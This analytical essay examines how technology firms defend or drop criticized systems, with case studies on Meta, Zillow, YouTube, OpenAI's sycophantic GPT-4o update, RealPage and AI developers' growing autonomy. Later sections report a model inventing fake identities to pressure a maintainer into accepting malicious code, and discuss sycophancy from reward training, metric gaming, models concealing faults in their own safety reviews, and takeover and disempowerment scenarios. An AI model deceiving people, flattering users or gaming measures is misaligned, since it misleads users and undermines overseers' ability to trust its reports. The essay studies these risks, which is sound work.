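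Suppose the ranked feed normally contains ten misleading posts in every thousand, and the newest-first feed contains eight. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's count to six during the study, the experiment will show that ranking reduces misinformation, although ranking increases it in an ordinary month. The result is correct for the weeks of the study, but it is weak evidence about the feed that people used before and after.

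Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution. The comparison is too harsh about Meta's motive, because the company had an obvious reason to act during a tense election whether or not anyone was studying it. Their complaint about disclosure is stronger. They say the paper did not report the measures, so reviewers and editors could not take them into account.

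Meta also shaped how the public learned of the results. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization. The experiments were too short to support that conclusion, and they couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* argues that news coverage often repeated the company's line, and treats this as a weakness of collaborations that depend heavily on the company under study.

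### Closing the outside tools

Researchers who don't work with a platform need another way to see what happens on it. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let them download large amounts of data. The companies restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They had a legitimate reason, because the consultancy had obtained its data through an academic's app.

Later restrictions are harder to explain as privacy measures. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to see which public posts were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some information that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how many people viewed a post, but is open to fewer people. X ended affordable data access for academics and told some to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120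 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Other researchers have asked users to share data directly. Laura Edelson and colleagues at New York University built a browser tool that let volunteers record the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook sent a legal demand and, in August 2021, disabled the researchers' accounts. The October 2025 preprint states incorrectly that Facebook sued the project. The company said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent good-faith research.

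When a company controls researchers' access to its data, it can also mislead them by accident. In an earlier programme, Social Science One, academics waited almost two years for Facebook's data and had no other data to check it against. After publishing several papers, they learned that it omitted about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not detect.

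In a newer project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, Meta will give four teams data about teenagers who use Instagram. The teams are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own staff had found that material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Withholding the posts protects the privacy of minors, but it also prevents the teams from checking that finding.

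### Small businesses against Apple

Companies also campaign publicly. In December 2020 Facebook, now Meta, bought full-page newspaper advertisements saying it was standing up to Apple for small businesses. Apple was about to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If someone looked at running shoes in a shop's app, Facebook could show them an ad for the shoes and later learn whether they had bought a pair. Without permission, Facebook would lose much of the information it used to do this.

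Facebook claimed that without personalized ads, the average small business would make over 60% less in sales for each dollar it spent on advertising. That figure overstated the loss small businesses faced from Apple's rule, which required apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Facebook could still personalize ads using what people did in its own apps.

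Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of whom had worked at Meta, later ran an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They estimated that the typical cost of winning a new customer would rise by about a third if Meta could not use data from outside its apps to decide who saw an ad. A shop with a fixed budget would win about a quarter fewer customers, a serious loss but well short of 60%. Small advertisers lost more than large ones. Guy Aridor and colleagues, who studied online shops after Apple's rule took effect in April 2021, also found that smaller firms that relied on Meta's ads did worst.

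Facebook was therefore right in its campaign about who would suffer, but it exaggerated how much and said little about its own stake. In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year, or more than 8% of its revenue. This is a rare public estimate of what one restriction costs a firm that depends on advertising. But the estimate is Meta's own, and the company was also losing advertising to TikTok and a weaker economy in 2022. Its revenue fell by 1% that year and grew by 16% in 2023.

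Apple had its own interests, since it also sells advertising. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined it €150 million for how it had carried out the rule, which the authority said particularly harmed smaller publishers. Some Facebook employees had objected in 2020 that their company was hiding behind small businesses. They had a point about the motive, but small businesses did suffer losses.

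### When a call for evidence is a way to delay

Meta, Odgers and many AI policy papers call for better evidence before governments act, and often they are right. Suppose that a night-time block on feeds would cost platforms $300 million a year, with an even chance of preventing $800 million of harm a year and an even chance of doing nothing. A one-year study could establish whether the block works. The table shows the expected benefit over two years, minus the cost of the block.

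| | First year (millions) | Second year (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the block and never study it | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| Adopt the block, study it, and repeal it if it fails | $100 | $250 | $350 |

Waiting for the study is better than acting without one, so the call for evidence is sound. But waiting costs $100 million compared with acting and studying at the same time, and the platforms save $300 million in compliance costs during the wait. The case for waiting is stronger if legislators would never repeal a useless rule, or if nobody could study the block once it applied to everyone.

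Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential but argue that too high a standard of proof can prevent anyone from collecting it. They would start with rules that produce information, such as requirements to document risks and report incidents, because they see a lack of evidence as a reason to adopt such rules. To show that demanding more evidence is an old delaying tactic, they compare recent statements about AI with a doctor's 1965 testimony that the US Congress should not act against tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. The wording is strikingly similar, but this does not show that the recent statements are insincere, since a sincere sceptic would use the same words.

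They also criticize a prominent article in favour of evidence-based AI policy because it did not list five of its 17 authors' links to companies. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research. These links do not weaken the article's argument, but it should have disclosed them to readers.

A company's conduct is a better guide to its motive than its wording. If it wants the question answered, it can say in advance what result would change its mind and give outsiders the data they need to test for that result. For example, the two-hour limit in Meta's settlement with the states applies only to teenagers in participating states, so researchers could compare them with teenagers elsewhere if Meta lets them see the data.

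## Comparing systems that firms gave up with systems they fought for

If revenue dependence drives defence, companies should drop criticized systems that earn little and fight for those that earn a lot. Five well-known cases allow a rough test. Facebook gave up face recognition, Zillow stopped buying houses, YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. RealPage fought for its software, which recommends rents to landlords. The comparison depends on how much each system earned, how strong the evidence of harm was, who pressured the company, how long it took to respond and what it did.

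### Facebook's face recognition

Facebook's software stored a template, a numerical description of a face, for each user who had the feature on. It compared new photos with these templates to suggest whom to tag, alert people to pictures of themselves and tell blind users which friends were in a photo.

In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, shut down its face recognition system and deleted more than a billion templates. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) attributed the decision to growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. Privacy groups had campaigned against the feature, and Good Morning America reported that critics alleged such algorithms were racially biased. But the feature seems to have been popular, since more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in.

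Facebook didn't charge for face recognition, so its direct income from the feature was probably close to zero. The alerts may have brought people back to the app, but Meta published no estimate of this effect. Forrester's *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform* suggests that the feature's costs had come to outweigh its benefits, though it gives no figures.

Facebook spent years in court before giving up the feature, which complicates what otherwise looks like an easy case for the theory. Users in Illinois sued in 2015 under a state law that requires consent before a company collects face data. Facebook tried to take the case to the US Supreme Court before settling for $650 million. The law sets damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so a million users could have claimed $1 billion over a feature that earned almost nothing. Facebook therefore had good reason to fight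 the claim even if it cared little about the feature.

Meta also gave up less than the deletion suggests. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021) reprints a comment by Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's effects on society, who pointed out that Meta was keeping DeepFace, the underlying model. Pesenti wrote that Meta would keep working on the technology for narrower uses, such as unlocking an account.

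### Zillow's house buying

Zillow, which runs a property website, began buying houses in 2018, using software to forecast what each would sell for three to six months later. In the third quarter of 2021 this business, Zillow Offers, brought in $1.17 billion of the company's $1.74 billion revenue, or 68%. In the press release that reported those figures, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

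Zillow gave up this system even though a large share of its revenue depended on it. The division that bought houses lost $422 million before tax that quarter, while the division that sold advertising and other services to estate agents made $130 million on less than half the revenue. Zillow had bought many houses for more than it now expected to sell them for, and wrote down their value by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow called the business too risky and too volatile.

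Revenue is a poor measure of dependence here because Zillow counted the full sale price of each house as revenue. If it bought a house for $400,000 and sold it for $404,000, it recorded $404,000 but had only $4,000 to cover repairs, staff and interest. Meta keeps far more of each dollar because an extra ad in a feed costs almost nothing to show. The theory works better if dependence means the share of profit a company would lose by giving up the system.

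Zillow's decision also provides little evidence about how companies treat critics, since no regulator was demanding that it stop. It is mild evidence against escalation of commitment, because managers abandoned a project they had championed for more than three years.

### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could mislead people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the September 11 attacks. The announcement followed a BuzzFeed investigation that found YouTube still suggesting conspiracy videos a year after promising to fix its recommendations (Fortune, 2019).

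YouTube paid people to rate videos, collecting up to nine opinions on each and using doctors to judge medical claims. It then trained models on the ratings to find similar videos. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, the company made more than 30 changes in 2019, and Americans' viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by an average of 70%. The 70% figure is YouTube's own measurement and excludes views that came through search or subscriptions.

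The change cost YouTube little revenue. YouTube estimated that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing. If they made up 0.5%, and half of that came from the recommendations YouTube was targeting, a 70% cut to that half would remove less than 0.2% of all viewing. The loss would be even smaller if some viewers watched other videos instead. Advertisers also dislike appearing beside conspiracy theories, so the change may have protected revenue.

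YouTube kept the rest of its recommender system, on which far more income depends. The case fits the theory if we consider only this particular change, which cost YouTube very little. It is not evidence of what YouTube would do if critics attacked autoplay or the ranking of ordinary videos.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, the company had added a reward for responses similar to those users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreement, so this reward, along with other changes, probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

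Before the launch, an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched it anyway. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) described reports that it supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April, began restoring the previous version the next day and later called the launch the wrong decision.

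OpenAI's revenue depended heavily on GPT-4o but not on the update. The older version had satisfied customers a week earlier and could replace the new one in about 24 hours. The economic model predicts a quick retreat when a firm loses so little by switching. OpenAI still deserves some credit, because its own test had suggested that people liked the flattering version, and a company that cared only about user approval might have kept it.

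### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time the pressure came from people who wanted to keep the old model, many of whom had grown attached to it. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

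OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The qualities these subscribers wanted to keep were similar to those critics had complained about in April.

OpenAI then tried to make GPT-4o easier to replace. It gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users choose a friendlier style or adjust the warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

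OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates demand, because people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. OpenAI had also made newer models the default, which would have reduced GPT-4o's use even among people who liked it.

A rough calculation shows how much revenue OpenAI risked by ignoring the protests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the company's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, and 0.1% of that is 500,000 people. If they all paid $20 a month and all cancelled, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or about 0.9% of its estimated revenue for 2025. The real loss was probably much smaller, since many would stay and OpenAI would save the cost of running an old model.

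Legal risk may also have mattered. Adam Raine's parents, who blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide, were suing over his conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement did not mention lawsuits. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company kept selling developers access to GPT-4o for use in their own software. This makes it less likely that OpenAI thought the model too dangerous to offer, although the model may pose different risks in a developer's software than in a chat with a lonely teenager.

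OpenAI's managers tried to remove a controversial model, then restored it within a day after customers defended it. The quick restoration therefore does not show that the managers were determined to defend the model. Income still mattered, because the customers whose requests counted were paying. Culpepper and Thelen describe users as a platform's allies against the government, but here users opposed the company, successfully in August and unsuccessfully in February.

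### RealPage's rent software

RealPage sells landlords software that recommends what rent to charge. Tenants began suing it and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, alleging that the software helped the landlords collude. The US government sued in 2024. Its amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), alleges that landlords shared private data with RealPage for use in recommending rents to their competitors.

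Suppose two neighbouring buildings each charge $2,000 for similar flats. A landlord with empty flats might cut the rent to $1,900, in case the neighbour does so first. Software with access to the neighbour's records could show that the neighbour isn't cutting rents, and recommend keeping the rent at $2,000. Tenants in both buildings would then pay more, even if the landlords never spoke.

RealPage denies ever fixing prices or helping others do so. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the company says that landlords can adjust more than 100 settings and often reject its recommendations, which include rent cuts. It adds that no customer can see another's data and that New York's attorney general investigated the software and took no action.

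In November 2025 RealPage settled with the US government, agreeing not to use competitors' current private data when recommending rents and to train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old. The settlement carried no fine. RealPage says current versions of the software already generate recommendations without competitors' private data, so it was agreeing to a change it had largely made.

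RealPage was far less willing to accept bans on the software. In April 2025, it sued Berkeley, California, over the city's ban. New York then became the first state to ban landlords from using such software to set rents, according to Multifamily Dive (2026). Foley & Lardner (2025) report that RealPage sued New York's attorney general on 26 November, shortly after the federal settlement. It argued that a rent recommendation is speech, and that the law restricted even advice based on public data.

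On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked part of the law while the case continues. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which has weaker protection than political speech, and called the decision a "close call". New York has asked Caproni to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

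RealPage therefore accepted a restriction that let it keep selling its product and fought one that would have stopped sales in a whole state. Both restrictions concerned the same software in the same year, so differences between companies can't explain the contrast. This is the best evidence in any of the five cases that the cost of a restriction affects the response. But RealPage could also have had a principled reason to treat them differently, because a ban on using public data restricts far more speech than a limit on private data. Caproni's ruling suggests that this free-speech argument was at least reasonable.

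RealPage told the court that landlords use its software for a very small fraction of New York's apartments. If so, the law threatened little of RealPage's income directly. The company probably worried that other states would copy the law.

RealPage also used the federal settlement in its defence. It argued that the settlement left nothing to decide in several states' antitrust claims, which the states dispute, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the tenants' lawsuit, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that such deals prevent five attorneys general from claiming damages for residents, though they can still seek fines and court orders. None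 of these settlements established whether the software raised rents.

RealPage is privately owned and has not published what share of its revenue comes from this software. It told the court only that the software was part of a broad portfolio.

### The cases side by side

| System | Share of the owner's income | Evidence of harm | Outside pressure | Time to respond | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
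| Facebook's face recognition | Probably close to zero | Untested claims about privacy and bias | Lawsuits, campaigners, lawmakers | Six years from the Illinois suit | Fought in court, then shut it down |
| Zillow's house buying | 68% of revenue, but at a loss | Large losses in its own accounts | Almost none | About a month after the quarter ended | Closed it |
| YouTube's borderline videos | Well under 1% of viewing | Mostly examples found by journalists | Press criticism | About a year | Recommended them less |
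| OpenAI's flattering update | Probably close to zero | Users' reports, which OpenAI accepted | Users and experts | Three days | Withdrew it |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | At most about 1% | Disputed claims in lawsuits | Customers who wanted to keep it | One day in August 2025 | Restored it, then retired it six months later |
| RealPage's rent software | Not published | Disputed, with no trial | Tenants, the US government, states | Three years to settle with the US government | Accepted limits on data but sued over bans |

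The cases of Facebook, YouTube and OpenAI's update fit the claim that companies give up systems that earn them little. Zillow's case contradicts the claim if dependence means share of revenue, but fits it if dependence means share of profit. RealPage's case can't confirm that companies fight for the systems that earn them most, because nobody outside the company knows how much its software earns.

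Even if the system RealPage fought for brought in the most income of the five main cases, that would be only weak evidence that income affects which systems companies fight for. There would be a one in five chance of this happening if income had no effect.

Evidence from Google and Meta is also mixed. Google fought hard for ad technology that earns a small part of its revenue, yet chose to verify its advertisers, whereas Meta resisted doing so. Meta accepted limits on teenagers' feeds only after losing before two juries.

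### Other explanations

Companies close money-losing businesses whether or not anyone criticizes them. Zillow would probably have stopped buying houses even if homeowners had praised it. Including such cases in the comparison makes it look as though low earnings weaken a company's resistance to critics, even though the company may not have faced any.

High-earning systems also attract more demands for change. They usually have more users, so they can harm more people, and their owners can afford bigger settlements. Suppose a company fights half of all such demands, regardless of what a product earns. If its main product attracts 20 demands and a minor one attracts two, the company will fight ten times over the main product and once over the minor one. To outsiders, it will seem to be defending its income even though it treats both products alike.

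The demands in these five cases also differed greatly. OpenAI had to restore the previous week's version of its software, whereas New York wanted landlords to stop following RealPage's recommendations altogether. OpenAI might have fought a law that banned chatbots from giving advice, just as RealPage might have quickly withdrawn a faulty update. The evidence of harm varied too, and a company may give way simply because its critics have convinced it.

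Another problem is that these cases are famous, while a company that quietly drops a profitable feature, or persuades a legislator to abandon a bill, may leave no public record. Including these two kinds of missing case would change the pattern in opposite directions.

### A better test

A researcher could start by listing every bill, regulator's request and lawsuit that sought to change a product in one industry over, say, five years. Other people, who did not know how the companies had responded, would then estimate how much profit each demand threatened and how strong the evidence of harm was. The researcher would wait for these estimates before checking which demands the companies fought.

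If companies fight 60% of costly demands and 30% of cheap ones, a researcher would need about 40 of each for an 80% chance of showing that the difference isn't just luck. It should be easy to find 80 demands made of social media companies. Estimating the costs is harder, because the best figures are in internal tests that companies rarely publish.

Comparing cases within one company would remove differences in culture and management. Meta has faced demands in many countries to verify advertisers, and the revenue at risk in each country depends on how many advertisers there would fail the check. If Meta resisted longest where the most revenue was at risk, after allowing for the size of the fines, that would support the theory better than any of the five cases here.

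Comparing companies that face the same law would also help. New York's ban covers other sellers of rent-setting software, including RealPage's competitor Yardi. If the courts uphold the law, researchers could check whether the sellers that earned the largest share of their profit from such software spent the most to fight it, but only if a court or regulator made them disclose the figures.

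## What would change with more autonomous and more central systems

RealPage's software recommends a rent, and a landlord decides whether to charge it. Newer AI models can work for hours without anyone approving each step, and companies in many industries are starting to rely on them. The first change is in autonomy and the second is in centrality. Centrality is how much income, how many customers and how many public services depend on a system. Autonomy is how long it acts without a person deciding what it does next. A payroll program is central to a company but has no autonomy, while an AI agent that plays online chess all night is highly autonomous even though no one depends on it.

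Facebook's feed is central to Meta and partly autonomous, since it ranks posts automatically using weights that people chose. If software also chose the weights, the feed would be more autonomous even if it earned no more money.

### More to lose, and more people who would lose it

As a system becomes more central, the firm has more at stake, and in the contest model a firm with more at stake spends more and wins more often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If a proposed rule cut that value by a tenth, shareholders would lose about $175 billion.

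At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune, or a quarter of Meta's 2025 revenue. But OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, The Next Web reported. If dependence means share of profit, the measure that best explained Zillow's decision, OpenAI has no profit to lose yet. Its investors, though, have paid for profits they expect later, and a restriction would threaten those.

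Their expectations rest on very fast growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the leading developers' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. By late November OpenAI's revenue had reportedly been flat for two months, so the financial stake could also shrink.

Customers may join the defence, though small ones add little. In the simplest version of a contest between groups, each side spends only what the member with the most at stake would spend alone, because the others leave the work to that member. Suppose a developer has 100 at stake in a proposed rule and its opponents have 25. Adding a customer with 60 at stake changes nothing, but a customer with 300 at stake takes over the defence and raises the chance of blocking the rule from 0.80 to 0.92, so the developer could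 win while barely lobbying.

How much a customer has at stake depends on its alternatives. Suppose a bank pays $10 million a year for a model that saves it $50 million, and a rival's model would save it $45 million at the same price. A ban on the first model alone would cost the bank $5 million a year. A ban on both would cost it $40 million, its whole net gain. Customers should therefore care much more about a rule that covers every developer than about one that covers a single developer. Developers have the opposite priorities, because they don't lose customers to a rival when a rule covers the whole industry.

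Some evidence suggests that dependent users have power. OpenAI's subscribers got GPT-4o back within a day, though their dispute was with their supplier, not a government. In the ad technology case, Judge Brinkema worried about disrupting a market that publishers relied on. It is still conjecture that hospitals or tax offices would protect an AI developer from a regulator. A government that depends on one supplier might equally become its harshest critic, because the government suffers from every failure and price rise. It can also write conditions into a contract without passing a law.

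### What models already do inside an AI company

The best evidence on autonomy comes from AI research itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), notes that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

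Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research work must speed up for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, research work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold speed-up.

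Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. That agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and framing, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no.

Models that do this much of the research will probably also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", though it fills only about two of the report's more than 180 pages, and the company's case does not rest on it. While a critical review from Claude would be worth reading, outsiders can learn little from a favourable one, because a safe model and a dangerous model that concealed its faults could both produce it.

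A developer that relies on AI may also employ fewer people who could object. Much of what outsiders know about Meta comes from former staff like Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, and from researchers who wrote down their doubts. If each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of taking a serious concern outside the company, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With five employees, the chance is 10%. This is conjecture for now, since according to Cotra the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate.

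Fewer staff could also mean less rationalization. In Bénabou's model, denial is more likely in large teams, so five engineers running a feed should be more realistic than 500. The written record might also improve, because a company can store every instruction that an AI agent receives and every action it takes, whereas Google let its employees' chats disappear after a day. Plaintiffs would still need a court to make the company keep those logs and hand them over.

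### Lobbying with AI

Software has been able to draft lobbying letters for several years. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay had an OpenAI model judge whether bills in Congress affected particular companies, then draft letters asking the bills' sponsors for changes. The model judged relevance better than it would have by always answering "irrelevant", while OpenAI's previous model did worse than that baseline.

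In a 2020 experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner e-mailed about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators answered GPT-3's letters only about two percentage points less often than the students'. A reply means that someone in the legislator's office treated the letter as a constituent's, but it doesn't show that the letter would change a vote.

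Making lobbying cheaper with AI doesn't necessarily favour companies. If AI halves the cost of influence for both sides, each side's chance of winning in the contest model stays the same, and legislators' offices get twice as much mail. If AI halves the cost only for the opponents, perhaps because the company already had all the lawyers it could use, the company's chance of winning falls from 0.80 to 0.67. For example, a parents' group that can't afford lawyers may gain more from a free AI-written first draft than Meta does.

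AI developers may have an advantage over their critics that Meta doesn't get from its feeds. They keep stronger models for their own use than they sell, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lobbyists don't have to state in US filings who or what drafted an argument, so outsiders can't tell whether developers use those models to argue against regulation.

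In all these cases, people decide to lobby and software helps them. The idea that an AI system might lobby on its own initiative to avoid a restriction remains conjecture, but one incident comes closer to it than drafting letters does. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, its Claude Mythos 5 model invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, and nothing in that account suggests the model was protecting itself. But inventing a crowd of people who all want the same thing is also a familiar lobbying tactic.

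### Christiano: getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two routes to disaster in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Measures such as profit and reported crime stand in for things people care about, and at first both improve together. As software gets better at improving the measures, it does so in ways that help nobody. Christiano expected that companies would eventually pursue profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators and doing worse.

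In Japan, Meta's staff deleted the scam ads that regulators' searches would find, which reduced the number of scams regulators found more than it reduced fraud. An AI agent instructed to lower that number might find the same method without any employee proposing it in a memo.

On the second route, training favours systems that tend to gain influence, because systems that perform well get more work and resources. Such a system would also do well on a safety test, so passing one proves little. Christiano thought many of these systems might fail together during a war or some other crisis, when people could not recover control. If so, the company and its system would have different interests, and the system might resist changes that the company wanted.

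The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that employers have always hired people who know more than they do. Economists' models allow for the employee keeping some extra gain, but they don't predict that the employer's losses explode when employees get cleverer. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined those models in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found that they rarely cover an agent much more capable than its employer, so economic theory doesn't settle whether losses would explode in that case.

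Facebook's history partly supports Hanson's side. The company stopped counting angry-face reactions when its staff saw how the reactions were affecting the feed. But staff could trace that problem to a single weight in a formula they had written. The same correction would be harder if nobody could tell which part of a model had caused the harm.

### Critch: nobody in charge

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. In one, companies automate their management because automated competitors make faster decisions. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, and their owners lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually people realize that the companies are using up what humans need to live, but by then people depend on them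 too much to stop them.

Critch's "agent-agnostic" processes continue regardless of who takes part. A company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't, so the roles in the market explain the result better than anyone's intentions. A regulator could convince every manager at one developer to slow down and change very little. A system could also remain unrestricted without anyone defending it if each company feared losing customers by restricting it first.

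Christiano replied that a company whose AI faithfully served its owners could be just as automated as other companies and nearly as efficient. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. His reply addresses the risk to shareholders well, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. For example, when Taiwan made Meta verify its advertisers, Meta's ad auction showed the blocked ads to people in other countries, and Meta's shareholders lost little.

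Critch's case would be stronger if he could cite one real industry where owners had tried to stop such a process and failed. Meta's settlement with the US states is a partial example, because the company made its stricter limits on teenagers depend on what TikTok and YouTube did. The settlement is also evidence that competitors can look for a way to stop the process together.

### Kulveit: institutions that no longer need people

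*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any sudden takeover, even if no AI system seeks power. Institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them.

The losses can reinforce one another. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from income tax and a twentieth from AI companies. A rule that slows AI would then cost the treasury little compared with unemployment. If the proportions reverse, the state itself depends on AI revenue, and the finance ministry has a reason to oppose the rule even if no one lobbies it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use wealth from AI to shape laws and culture in favour of more AI.

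The usual reply is that people would still vote and own property, and could have capable AI systems of their own to argue for them. Norway has remained a responsive democracy despite earning a great deal from oil, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found the oil. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit objects that such replies keep moving the problem, because they rely on the state to protect people if the economy fails them, and on some other institution if the state does.

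Kulveit has a point, although constitutions also normally rely on safeguards that back one another up. The argument depends mostly on how central AI systems are, and its first step, AI taking over paid work, has begun. There is much less evidence for the later step, in which governments stop responding to citizens because they no longer need their taxes.

### Inspectors at Anthropic

If a developer's models produce more of the evidence on their own safety, outsiders have more reason to check it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies this access as a way for the company to be publicly accountable without publishing information that is commercially sensitive or would help malicious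 actors. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can, however, require some redactions. METR published three reviews of Anthropic that autumn, on differing terms.

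| | What METR saw | What Anthropic redacted | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (models acting against their developer's wishes), October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Nothing | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Speed of AI research, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI |
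| Risks from automated research, November | A private version of the risk report and other internal data | Details that METR describes in general terms | Catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they may have crossed a warning threshold |

Anthropic had the right to block publication of the October review but didn't use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review with no redactions was also the one with the least access, so counting redactions is a bad way to measure openness, because a company has less to redact when it shows reviewers less.

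Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety argument if rapid progress is dangerous, but Anthropic would make the same redactions for commercial reasons even if it weren't. Mowshowitz passes on the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. If competitors are the only concern, Anthropic should not much mind letting legislators read the full text in private.

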